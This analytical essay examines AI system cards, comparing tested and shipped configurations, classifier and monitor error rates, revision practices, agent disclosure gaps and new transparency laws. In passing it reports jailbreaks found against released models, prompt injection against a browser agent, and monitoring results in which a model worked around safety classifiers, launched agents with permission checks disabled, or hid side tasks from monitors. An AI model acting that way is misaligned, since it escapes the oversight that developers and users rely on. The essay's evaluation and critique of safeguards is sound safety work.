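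The card is inconsistent about which safeguards Mythos 5.1 has. In the summary, Anthropic describes Mythos as the same model with "more permissive safeguards", but in the section on testing it writes that Mythos "has no safeguards". Probably the testers ran Mythos without classifiers, while approved customers get a version with some of them. The trained refusals remain in either case, since Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models. The Mythos results are therefore the card's closest measurement of the released weights alone, but approved customers may not get exactly the configuration that was tested.

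Labelling errors can matter as much as measurement errors. Two days after releasing the June card, Anthropic had to correct figure labels in three sections from "Mythos" to "Fable".

Anthropic sometimes applies a result from one configuration to the other. In the launch post for Fable 5, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 showed a low level of misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving users or cooperating with misuse, and reasoned that Fable 5 would be similar because the underlying model was the same. This inference is sensible for the answers that Fable writes itself, but weaker for flagged requests, which another model answers. The September card includes a section on how these fallbacks affect the behaviour tests.

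### What the safeguards cost

Testing both configurations on the same tasks lets readers estimate how much the safeguards hinder harmless users. Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 percentage points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. Paddo notes that Anthropic put the two scores in one table for the first time and attributed the gap to cybersecurity safeguards, although the tasks were unrelated to cybersecurity.

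The gap is not enough to determine how often the classifier fired. If the system hands over whole tasks, the gap is roughly the share of tasks handed over multiplied by the difference between the two models' success rates on those tasks. A 5.1-point gap could therefore mean that the system handed over about 13% of the harmless tasks, if the fallback model succeeds 40 points less often on them, or about 26%, if the difference is only 20 points.

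Without such a comparison, people can mistake a change in safeguards for a change in the model. When Fable 5 returned in July after several weeks offline, many users were convinced it had become less intelligent. According to paddo, outside testers showed within a day that the weights were the same and that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

In November, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% on Terminal-Bench-Science and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, a gap of 0.7 points. This is a different test from Terminal-Bench, so the smaller gap isn't evidence that the safeguards were reducing performance less than before. Fable 5.1 had scored 52.6%, so the new weights made a much bigger difference.

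In the November table, Anthropic gives scores with safeguards on unless it notes otherwise, but all the Claude scores for cybersecurity and protein design come from Mythos or from Opus 5.5 "without safeguards". The table has no Fable scores in these two areas, although it appears on a page that advertises Fable. Fable's users would often get an Opus model's answer to such requests. The labels are clear enough for a careful reader, but someone who copies only the top number into a product comparison would credit Fable with abilities that its classifiers restrict.

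### What changed between June and November?

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, although it expected this to frustrate legitimate users. The alternative was to delay the release for weeks or months while Anthropic improved the classifiers. Mowshowitz estimated that the safeguards as a whole fired about 5% of the time, and called them imprecise because Anthropic had focused on avoiding false negatives.

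Anthropic soon had to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, when the US government imposed export controls on them in June after someone found a jailbreak for Fable 5. By the time the models returned, Anthropic had added a classifier that blocked this technique "in over 99% of cases", according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026).

That figure measures only how often the classifier catches one known technique. It doesn't show how the classifier handles other techniques or how many harmless requests it blocks. Even for the known technique, "over 99%" is less reassuring if people can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. In practice the attempts wouldn't be independent, and Anthropic could suspend the account long before the hundredth.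 The protection then depends on both the classifier and the monitoring, so testing the classifier alone measures only part of it.

In August, Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's rules and retrained it, which reduced biology fallbacks by about 85%. People asking about symptoms or lab results now usually got Fable's answer. This is a large improvement for them, but the 85% counts all fallbacks, including those that were correct. Suppose the old classifier flagged 600 of 1,000 biology requests, 20 of them correctly. An 85% cut leaves 90 flags. If these include all 20 correct ones, false positives have fallen from 580 to 70. If the new classifier misses ten of the 20, false positives have fallen to 80, with the same 85% cut. Anthropic checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use requests, which is consistent with either outcome.

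According to the September card, Anthropic loosened the cybersecurity safeguards on Fable 5.1 to let any user look for vulnerabilities in source code. But because the model had become better at hacking, Anthropic kept a wide safety margin, and the classifiers were still more likely to fire than those on Opus 5. Anthropic was working to make them more robust and reduce their false positive rate.

The results for the weights also changed. Simula, a Norwegian research institute, compared the June card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the model reads. Mythos 5 also handled self-harm risks worse than before. Simula objected that the June card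 reported these declines quietly, under a reassuring headline. By September, Anthropic was calling Mythos 5.1 its most robust model so far on an outside prompt injection test. The executive summary now included the increase in bad answers to harmful requests, which partly meets Simula's objection.

Mowshowitz (2026) found in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the two configurations still differed only in their safeguards, mainly those for biology and cybersecurity. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic invites organisations in both fields to apply for Mythos. In September, it had opened the relaxed biology safeguards to approved applicants and promised to do the same soon for the cybersecurity ones.

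In the November card's biology trials, teams using Mythos 5.2 had 16 hours for a research task. Of the 16 people working on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 thought they could not have finished in that time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. But no report scored more than three out of ten for feasibility, and Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not reached its threshold for novel weapons.

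Mowshowitz agreed with this conclusion but asked what score would have crossed the threshold. The trial is mainly evidence that safeguards are needed. It measures what the model can contribute without the biology classifiers, whereas a Fable user who asked for the same help would probably have got a response from Opus 5 instead.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and what the model will do depends on who is using it. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach "Critical" for cybersecurity, the level above "High" in the company's framework for severe risks. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that ordinary users could have it do defensive work, such as reviewing code for security, but not create exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws. Before the release, OpenAI announced that a group of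 testers would get the advanced cybersecurity abilities first, and that access through a programme called Daybreak Blue would follow to expand defensive use.

Android Central also reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym. Since the public version refuses to create exploits, these scores presumably describe a configuration that most customers can't use. Anthropic's two names make this easier to notice, but separate names don't make scores comparable between companies. In Anthropic's November table, the OpenAI entry for CyScenarioBench is "GPT-6 Cyber" rather than Astra, and according to a footnote, each company's score comes from different tasks.

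OpenAI says it trained Astra to refuse harmful cybersecurity requests more reliably and to respect safety restrictions. It also added misuse protections and monitoring that can stop potentially unauthorised activity. As evidence, OpenAI cites a retrospective test of an earlier incident involving Hugging Face. It believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident, which implies that they were not active on the system involved. The test is a useful check on one known failure, but it covers the older safeguards, so the claim that Astra's are "even stronger" needs separate evidence.

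Some of the monitoring is meant to detect misbehaviour by the model rather than by its users. OpenAI says in the system card that it relies mainly on training to prevent such behaviour and uses monitoring as an additional layer. This monitoring covers all outside use in which Astra works with tools, and OpenAI devotes significant computing power to it.

OpenAI reports that in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its programming agent, the monitor flagged Astra for serious misaligned behaviour about half as often as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may have behaved better, or the monitor may have missed a larger share of its misbehaviour. Suppose Sol misbehaved 100 times and the monitor caught 80 of those cases. Astra would get 40 flags if it misbehaved 50 times and the monitor still caught 80%, or if it misbehaved 100 times and the monitor caught only 40%.

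This is a concern with Astra because OpenAI reports in the same card that the model's monitorability has decreased since GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning it is harder to tell from the outside what the model is doing. OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing this decline alongside the favourable result. But we still can't tell from the number of flags how much of the improvement is genuine without an estimate of how many cases the monitor misses.

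Anthropic's September card has a similar weakness. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or started other agents with their permission checks disabled in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. This figure counts only the cases that the monitoring caught, so the true rate could be higher. Anthropic also rates the model among its most capable at controlling what appears in its reasoning and at carrying out side tasks undetected, which it treats as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

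### Checks before and after an image

The layers of safeguards are easiest to follow in a product that does one thing, such as ChatGPT Images 2.0. Its safety stack checks the request and any uploaded pictures, then the finished image.

Each check can catch problems that the others can't. Whether an instruction such as "remove the coat" is harmless depends on the picture the user uploads with it. Only the final check can catch a forbidden image made from an innocent request. OpenAI had encountered that problem with DALL·E 3, which sometimes drew public figures the user had not named.

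A test of the final check alone would not give the product's failure rate. Suppose users make 1,000 requests for forbidden images, and the early checks stop 800. Of the other 200, 50 produce acceptable images and 150 produce forbidden ones. If the final check catches 90% of the forbidden images, 15 reach users, or 1.5% of the original requests. If the company switched off the early checks and three quarters of all 1,000 requests produced forbidden images, the final check would still miss 10% of them, but 75 would reach users.

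### Existence, testing and error rates

A developer may report that a safeguard exists, that it has tested the safeguard, or how often the safeguard makes each kind of mistake. These three kinds of statement are easy to confuse. The table separates them for the safeguards of Fable and Astra.

| Safeguard | Reported test or result | What that result leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fable 5, biology classifier (August) | Fallbacks fell by about 85%; it still "generally" fires on harmful and dual-use requests | The share of harmful requests it misses |
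| Fable 5, new classifier (July) | Blocks one known technique in over 99% of cases | Other techniques, and harmless requests blocked |
| Fable 5.1, cybersecurity classifiers | Fewer false positives than Fable 5 at launch | The actual rate, and the share of harmful requests missed |
| Astra, protections against misuse | Earlier safeguards would have prevented one incident, in OpenAI's view | How well the newer safeguards work, in either direction |
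| Astra, monitoring for misaligned behaviour | About half as many serious flags as GPT-5.6 Sol | The share of misbehaviour missed, and the share of false alarms |

Each of these safeguards has been tested in some way, but none of the results in the table gives both the rate of misses and the rate of false alarms. OpenAI reported both in 2023 for DALL·E 3's image classifier, publishing the share of sexual images it caught and its false alarm rate, before and after retraining.

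Developers have a good security reason to keep some details private. With the full text of a classifier's rules and a list of its mistakes, people could word harmful requests to get past it. Anthropic warns that sophisticated actors already know how to disguise their intentions in this way. Nick Clegg gave much the same reason when Meta withheld some of the signals it used to detect harmful content.

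A common objection is that outsiders have to take the developer's word for how well the safeguards work. Simula found that nobody outside Anthropic could reproduce several of the strongest results in the June card, because they depended on internal testing software, very large computing budgets or configurations unavailable through the public API. It found similar limits in the OpenAI and Google cards, but judged that Anthropic gave more information than either about comparisons between models and about test material that had leaked into training data.

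Security is a much stronger reason to withhold a safeguard's rules than its error rates. A reader who learns that a classifier misses 3% of harmful requests and blocks 2% of harmless ones doesn't learn how to word a request that it would miss. A very detailed breakdown by subject could show attackers where the classifier is weakest, so a developer might reasonably publish the overall rates and give the breakdown only to trusted testers.

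Outsiders can also check how often a safeguard acts on harmless requests more easily than how often it misses harmful ones. Anyone with a Fable account can send the model harmless questions and count the fallbacks, much as the testers did in July. This works only if users can tell when a safeguard has acted. Simula criticised Anthropic for a measure in the June release that reduced performance on some advanced tasks without explicitly telling users. The measure appears to be the initial safeguard on AI development work, which Anthropic had replaced by 11 June, according to its changelog. To estimate the share of harmful requests that a classifier misses, outsiders would have to send it large numbers of them, and the company might reasonably suspend their accounts. The public therefore depends almost entirely on the developer and the testers it approves for that figure.

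## What do the cards say about deployment and later changes?

To tell whether a card's test results apply to the system they use, readers need to know who can access the system and through which product, because a company may filter its app and its API differently. They need to know which tools the system has, since a chatbot that can send email can do more damage than one that only writes text. They also need to know its settings, its system prompt and how the company monitors use. It helps to know whether the company's staff used the model before release, because ordinary work can reveal problems that tests miss.

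In *Blueprints of Trust*, five employees of the software company Red Hat propose that cards also cover less visible parts of the system, such as stored copies of earlier requests and the access rules for connected databases. They argue that these access rules often matter more than the model when an assistant answers questions from a company's files.

The table compares this list with three cards: OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) for its video generator, and Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

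| Fact | GPT-5.5 | Sora 2 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Access | General, with more cybersecurity help for verified users | By invitation at first | Fable for the public, Mythos for vetted partners |
| Product | ChatGPT and the API | Website and iPhone app, with an API planned | Claude's apps and the API |
| Tools | Web research, programming, documents, computer use | None described | Tests cover programming, computer use and web browsing |
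| Settings | A Pro setting with more computing power | Stricter limits for users under 18 | Effort levels, at least for some tests |
| System prompt | Holds rules on asking for confirmation; no full text | Not described | Updates to the claude.ai prompt largely fixed some problems |
| Monitoring | Two-stage cybersecurity monitor and account reviews | User reports, automatic checks and human review | Classifiers, and monitoring of pilot use |
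| Staff use before release | A near-final version, in programming work; no dates | Not described | Examples of staff tasks |

The two OpenAI cards are weakest on the system prompt and on staff use. OpenAI uses the system message to tell GPT-5.5 when to ask before a risky action, partly so that it can update these rules quickly. Without the full text, a reader can't tell whether OpenAI has changed the rules since it tested them. The system prompt matters for Claude too, since Anthropic largely dealt with the June models' poorer handling of suicide and self-harm by changing the claude.ai prompt.

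OpenAI doesn't say how many employees used GPT-5.5 or for how long, but it did use their work to test the model. It took recent programming sessions in which GPT-5.4 or a near-final GPT-5.5 had been working for staff, and had the finished model continue them with simulated tools. A monitor rated each continuation for misbehaviour from 0 to 4. GPT-5.5 and its predecessor each reached level 3 in 0.01% of cases, and neither reached level 4.

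OpenAI also measured how much the monitor misses, which companies rarely publish. In repeated runs on 21 real transcripts that people had rated at level 3, the monitor caught 97.6%. OpenAI then removed each kind of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions to simulate kinds nobody had anticipated. The monitor still rated 95% of the serious cases at level 2 or higher, but fewer than half at level 3. Since OpenAI's reviewers mainly read transcripts at levels 3 and 4, they might never see most cases of a new kind. OpenAI was working on passing unusual lower-rated cases to them.

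### Six models in one card

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) covers a product that chose between models for its users. In ChatGPT, a fast model, gpt-5-main, answered most questions, and gpt-5-thinking answered the harder ones. A router chose between them based on the type and difficulty of the conversation, the tools it needed, and requests such as "think hard about this". Once users reached a usage limit, "mini" versions of both models took over. The card also covers a "nano" version for developers and gpt-5-thinking-pro, which is gpt-5-thinking with more computing power.

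Most of the safety results are for individual models. In one test, where requests for help with nonviolent crime were hidden inside known jailbreaks, gpt-5-thinking responded safely 99.5% of the time and gpt-5-main 93.4%. About 6% of such requests would get an unsafe response if the router sent 90% of them to gpt-5-main, and about 3.6% would if it sent half. OpenAI kept training the router on signals such as when people switched models, so ChatGPT's failure rate could change after publication even if both models stayed the same.

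A smaller version of a model can be better at a dangerous task than the larger one. In simulated attacks on computer networks, gpt-5-thinking-mini solved one scenario in two of 30 attempts without hints, while the larger gpt-5-thinking solved none of the scenarios. OpenAI thinks this is probably because the larger model typically worked on each problem for less time. It judged that neither model posed a high cybersecurity risk.

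OpenAI ran its tests for severe risks at a setting customers couldn't choose, which let the model give longer answers than the API's "high" verbosity setting allowed. This is reasonable because underestimating a model's dangerous abilities is worse than overestimating them, but customers may not get exactly the same scores.

OpenAI tested parts of the finished product. Two outside groups spent two weeks looking for prompt injection attacks through ChatGPT's connectors, which link it to services such as email. Testing the models alone could not have revealed faults in the connectors. The groups reported 47 findings, ten of them notable. Before release, OpenAI changed its safeguards and how it handled connectors, and it planned further work on the remaining risks.

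### GPT-5.5 and its Pro setting

GPT-5.5 Pro uses the same model as GPT-5.5, with a setting that runs more computation in parallel. OpenAI treats GPT-5.5's safety results as "strong proxies" for Pro. It tested Pro separately only where it thought the setting could affect the risks or the safeguards needed, which was in some of the biology and cybersecurity tests. It did much the same with GPT-5, rerunning the biology tests for gpt-5-thinking-pro but not the general safety tests.

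The separate results show why the setting matters. On a multiple-choice test of hands-on knowledge relevant to biological weapons, GPT-5.5 scored below the experts' consensus score of 80% when refusals were excluded, while Pro scored 81.67%. On a biochemistry test, GPT-5.5 gained 1.35 percentage points over its predecessor and Pro gained 8.29, about six times as much. Both gains were below the 30% jump that OpenAI had decided in advance would call for further investigation.

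The ordinary version is probably a better proxy for whether Pro refuses than for what Pro can do. Refusal depends largely on training, which the two share, while extra computation can improve any answer the model gives. OpenAI's choice of which tests to repeat on Pro fits this reasoning. Mowshowitz, in *GPT 5.5*, thought the approach was fine in most cases. OpenAI could easily check it by running a small sample of the refusal tests on Pro and publishing the results.

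Many of the tests also leave out the product's filters. From a sample of recent conversations, OpenAI estimated that 0.056% of GPT-5.5's responses might break its harassment policy. It expects the real rate in ChatGPT to be lower because other safeguards would catch some of these responses. In the card for a related model, GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI explains that it tests "the base model, without system-level safeguards" to make sure the model is safe enough by itself. This is sensible because filters can fail. In the GPT-4 card, however, "base model" meant the version that had only learned to predict text.

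The system can also change between testing and release. In the first half of April, SecureBio tested two earlier versions of GPT-5.5 that differed slightly from the released model, so it planned to repeat the tests. After six hours of expert work, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, found a jailbreak that succeeded on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had provided. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI couldn't verify that the final ones worked because the version OpenAI supplied had a configuration issue.

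OpenAI reports that the launch configuration blocked all the serious cybersecurity jailbreaks that its other outside testers had found and verified. This is useful evidence about those attacks, but the card doesn't establish whether AISI's attack, or a variation on it, would still have worked at launch.

### The staged release of Sora 2

The Sora 2 card describes deployment in more detail because OpenAI used the release plan as a safeguard. When Sora 2 came out on 30 September 2025, OpenAI limited access to invited users. It restricted all video uploads and any uploaded image showing a photorealistic person. It also blocked videos of real people unless they had agreed to appear through the cameo feature. The card doesn't give the number of invitations or the conditions for expanding access.

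OpenAI tested the safeguards with thousands of prompts that its red teaming had produced. A "helpful-only" version of the model made the videos, so that the model's own refusals wouldn't hide what the filters missed. These are four of the six categories:

| Category | Unsafe content blocked | Harmless content allowed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-harm | 99.7% | 94.6% |
| Violence and gore | 95.1% | 97.0% |
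| Sexual content without a real person's likeness | 96.0% | 96.2% |
| Extremism and hate | 96.8% | 99.1% |

Here OpenAI gives both error rates that are missing for Fable's and Astra's safeguards. The self-harm filter misses very little but wrongly blocks 5.4% of harmless content, the highest rate of the six. OpenAI could have made it less strict, at the risk of letting more dangerous videos through.

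These rates describe the safeguards at launch, and OpenAI warns that specific safeguards may change. If it later allowed more uploads, people could make kinds of video that the test prompts might not have covered. OpenAI promises a visible moving watermark on videos downloaded from its own website and app, but the card doesn't say whether videos made in another company's product through the planned API would have one.

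### When the system changes after publication

Anthropic revised the Fable 5 card on 11 June 2026, two days after publishing it, partly because it had replaced the safeguard on AI development work with one that passes such requests to an Opus model. The changelog on the card's second page lists the sections Anthropic rewrote as a result. It also records that Anthropic removed a footnote about the earlier safeguard, but readers need an old copy of the card to read the footnote.

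On 25 June, Anthropic corrected the executive summary's rating of alignment risk, the risk that the model itself will act against people's intentions, from "low" to "very low" to match the detailed section. The summary had overstated Anthropic's rating of the risk for 16 days. An error in the other direction could have misled people who were deciding whether to rely on the model. Anthropic also admitted that it had described a change to one benchmark's grading but had produced the published scores before making that change.

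Both revised versions still have 9 June on the cover, so the title and date don't identify which version someone is citing. The changelog also doesn't cover later changes. Anthropic explained its August rewrite of the biology classifier in a separate post, which a reader with a June copy of the card would have to find.

OpenAI gives less detail about its revisions. It published the GPT-5.5 card on 23 April 2026 and updated it the next day to add more about API safeguards. The introduction mentions the update but doesn't identify the new passages. A reader who saved the release-day copy couldn't tell from it that a fuller version existed.

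Also on 24 April, OpenAI added a section to the GPT-5 card, more than eight months after that model's release. It covers how well a monitor can work out what GPT-5 is doing from its chain of thought, and reports that this is easier than with the older o3. OpenAI dated the section clearly, but the top of the page still says "Published August 7, 2025". The results are useful to people studying the model now, though they can't have informed the decision to release it. The addition also changed the numbering, so an old reference to section 5 now points to the wrong section.

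Both of these cards are on a website OpenAI maintains for deployment safety. Web pages are easy to correct, but a correction in one card doesn't automatically reach the others. In the GPT-5 card, gpt-5-thinking scores 46.2% on HealthBench Hard, a test of difficult medical conversations. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI gives GPT-5 a score of 41.6 on the same test, or 34.7 after a new adjustment that penalises long answers. OpenAI explains that it changed how it runs the test and recalculated the older scores. But it left the 46.2% in the GPT-5 card, even though it edited that card the day after publishing the new figures. A reader who compared the 46.2% with GPT-5.5's adjusted score of 31.5 would see a drop of almost 15 points, when the like-for-like drop, from 34.7, is about three.

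OpenAI has sometimes written a separate addendum for a large new feature. Its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) accompanied the addition of image generation, which let GPT-4o make photorealistic pictures and alter pictures that users supplied. The addendum covers only the "marginal risks", meaning those that the new feature adds. An addendum leaves the original card intact, so readers can see what the company reported at each stage. However, they have to know that the addendum exists, and they need both documents to understand the current system.

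A changelog like Anthropic's, together with copies of every earlier version, would avoid most of these problems. It would take very little work, since the company already has the old files.

### Products built by other companies

None of these methods helps when another company builds a product on the model. Suppose a travel company uses GPT-5.5 for a booking assistant. The company writes the system prompt, connects the payment system and decides what the assistant may do unsupervised. OpenAI lets developers change when the model must ask for confirmation. If the travel company lets the assistant buy tickets without asking, OpenAI's results for its own confirmation rules don't apply. OpenAI couldn't have described this assistant in its card, so customers depend on the travel company to document it.

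*The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, reports that companies selling such products rarely publish this information. The index is the latest edition of a survey of AI agents, which are systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks with limited supervision. The researchers chose 30 prominent agents available at the end of 2025 and recorded 45 pieces of information about each, from public sources and correspondence with the developers. They counted only information about the agent itself, so Claude's system card did not count for a product built on Claude. Almost all the agents relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models.

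Eight of the 45 items cover safety, including protective measures, risk evaluations and outside testing. The researchers found no information for 135 of the 240 safety entries across the 30 agents, or 56%.

| Type of agent | Number of agents | Safety entries with no public information |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chat | 12 | 42 of 96 (44%) |
| Browser | 5 | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Enterprise (for automating business tasks) | 13 | 69 of 104 (66%) |

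Only four of the 30 agents had their own system card: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, all from companies that also make the underlying models. (A case study in the same paper counts only two, without explaining the difference.) Developers disclosed no internal safety test results for 25 of the agents, and there was no information about outside testing for 23. According to the AI Agent Index website, 13 agents had frontier levels of autonomy, and the developers of only four of those disclosed any safety evaluation of the agent.

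An empty entry means the researchers found no public information, so the company may have tested its agent and kept the results private. Staufer and colleagues gave companies four weeks to correct their entries, but only four of the 30 made substantive comments. The figures therefore reveal little about how safe the agents are, but they are good evidence that a customer would struggle to find out.

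Perplexity's Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent, shows what a card for the underlying model would miss. Once a user gives Comet a task, there is little opportunity to intervene. In 2025, security researchers found that it could treat text on a malicious web page as commands, and that attackers could use specially made web addresses to extract data from services connected to it. The harm from such an attack depends on which accounts Comet can reach. Perplexity had published research on defending against such attacks, but Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation or outside testing of Comet itself. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* calls Comet one of the riskiest and least transparent agents in the Index.

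Missing documents suggest more danger with some agents than with others. HubSpot's Breeze agents can also run without approval when an event triggers them, but they work mostly inside a company's own databases and tools, which limits the harm they can do to outsiders.

### Two proposals from 2025

The Red Hat employees proposed a Hazard-Aware System Card, which a company would update throughout a system's life. It would include a diagram of the system, a log of known hazards, the safeguards against each one and a history of fixes. Every hazard would get a number, much as security flaws in ordinary software get CVE numbers in a public catalogue.

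*Blueprints of Trust* uses an invented health chatbot to show how a card could record changes after deployment. Users discover that they can get dangerous medical advice by asking about celebrity wellness trends. The company records the problem as hazard ASH-2025-0142, makes a filter more sensitive to celebrity names in medical questions and adds an instruction to the system prompt. It then publishes version 1.3 of the card, which lists the hazard, the fix and the parts of the system that changed. Anthropic's changelog for Fable 5 mostly records corrections to the document, whereas the chatbot's card would record changes to the product.

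The example also shows what the format could still leave out. The new entry records that the company strengthened its safeguards, but not how often the trick worked before and after. The incident report is available only inside the company. The history goes from version 1.0 to 1.2 with no entry for 1.1, the sort of gap the proposal is meant to prevent. The Red Hat employees would have software generate much of the card, which should help prevent such gaps. They admit that letting companies number their own hazards would be confusing, because two companies could use the same number for different problems. They would prefer that a central body assign the numbers, but none exists.

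*Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes a file of rules for a deployed agent. Each rule specifies the actor, the action, what the action affects and the conditions, then allows the action, denies it or sends it to a person for a decision. For example, a bank could allow its agent to pay invoices under €1,000, require approval for larger ones and deny any payment to a new account. An exception needs a named approver, a reason and a time limit. Software can check that the file is complete and compare it with earlier versions.

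A Policy Card would list what an agent may do without asking, information that the Index often lacked. But checking the file doesn't show that the agent obeys it. If separate software reads the rules and blocks forbidden payments, the bank has a real safeguard. If the model only receives the rules as instructions, a jailbreak or a hidden command on a web page might cause it to ignore them. Mavračić intends the cards to work with enforcement software, so a buyer should ask whether that software is in place.

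Neither proposal seems to have influenced the major developers' cards so far. The GPT-5.5 card has no numbered hazards or Policy Card, and Anthropic's changelog for Fable 5 is an ordinary dated list. It is unclear whether other companies have adopted either format. Red Hat has published a template for its card, and a business could use a Policy Card internally without saying so publicly.

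## Must developers publish a card, and does anyone check it?

Until 2025, AI companies in the United States and Europe published cards because they chose to or had promised to. Since 1 January 2026, California has required developers of the largest models to publish some of what a card usually contains.

### Promises without penalties

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, voluntarily promised the White House that they would publish a report on each significant new model more powerful than the models then available, such as GPT-4. The reports would cover safety tests, limits on performance, effects on fairness and other social risks, and the results of adversarial testing. The companies could leave out findings on dangerous abilities if publishing them would be irresponsible. The commitments set no deadline and no penalty for failing to publish a report.

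In May 2024, 16 companies, this time including xAI, signed a second set of commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each agreed to publish a safety framework, its own rules for handling severe risks, by a summit in France the following February. They also agreed to be open about how they carried out these rules, unless openness would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. They didn't specifically agree to publish a card for every model.

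Some companies promised more in their own policies. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) quotes OpenAI's promise to publish the scope of its tests, its results for each category of severe risk and its reasons for deploying a model. Anthropic promised to release "key information" about testing and deployment, without sensitive details.

### Three disputed releases in 2025

| Model | Release | Card | Company's explanation |
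| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March | 16 April, 22 days later | The release was experimental |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April | None | It was not a frontier model |
| Grok 4 | 9 July | 20 August, 42 days later | None at the time |

Google offered Gemini 2.5 Pro to paying subscribers first and to free users within days. A Google product head told TechCrunch that Google would publish the card when the model was generally available. When the first card appeared, critics complained that it was sparse and that the public had already been using the model for weeks. Google published a fuller report on 27 June. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was keeping them.

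Google's explanation is weak, because calling a release experimental doesn't reduce what people can do with the model. OpenAI had a better argument for GPT-4.1, which was less capable than o3, a model it released two days later with a system card. But o3's safety results don't apply to GPT-4.1, which was trained differently. Critics also pointed out that GPT-4.1 was a clear improvement on OpenAI's earlier models. The 2023 promise arguably covered it, since it was more powerful than GPT-4. OpenAI later posted some of GPT-4.1's safety results on a web page that compares its models.

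Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised xAI for releasing Grok 4 without a card. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but nobody outside xAI could judge the tests until the results appeared six weeks later.

### What the law now requires

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for developers of general-purpose AI models, and a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives them a way to comply. The code has a documentation form for general-purpose models and a separate safety report for those with "systemic risk", broadly the most powerful ones.

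| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU documentation form | EU safety report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What triggers the duty | Deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model | Largely as in California | Putting a general-purpose model on the EU market | Putting a model with systemic risk on the EU market |
| What must be public | A transparency report | A transparency report | Contact details, but not the form | A summary, if needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |
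| What a company may withhold | Trade secrets and details that would harm security or public safety | Largely as in California | The whole form, from the public | Security details and commercial secrets, from the public summary |
| Status in December 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Duties apply; enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 | Duties apply; enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 |

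All four duties apply to a model only once a company makes it available to others. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Its developer must publish the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions on use and a way to contact the company. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how much outside evaluators were involved.

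The law lets a developer meet these requirements "as part of a larger document, including a system card or model card". It treats the two names alike, although NTIA had distinguished them. It also requires much less than most cards contain. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A company could therefore comply without reporting error rates for different groups of people, although reporting them was the main purpose of the 2018 model card.

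SB 53 would have affected the three disputed releases differently. Developers must publish the transparency report before or when they deploy a model, so Grok 4's card would have been 42 days late if the model was above the computing threshold. Google might have argued that its experimental release was mainly for evaluation, which the law doesn't count as deployment, but that would have been hard to defend once anyone could use the model. OpenAI's view that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model would have been irrelevant, because the law defines frontier models by computing power. OpenAI hasn't published how much computing power it used for GPT-4.1, so outsiders can't tell whether the law would have applied.

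SB 53's threshold also leaves out some important models. For example, the law would not have required the gpt-oss model card. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b for 2.1 million H100 chip-hours. An H100 can do at most about 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision, so the training run used at most about 7.6 × 10^24 operations, or 8% of the threshold.

A model that only the developer's staff use doesn't need a public report either. Large developers must instead send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

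The law is less clear about whether a company must issue a new report when it changes its safeguards. It requires one for a "substantially modified" model, but each large developer describes in its own framework how it decides what counts as a substantial modification. When Anthropic rewrote Fable 5's biology classifier, the model's weights stayed the same, so the company could reasonably have decided that no new report was due. However, the law defines an AI model as a kind of "system", which leaves some room to argue that a change to the safeguards counts too.

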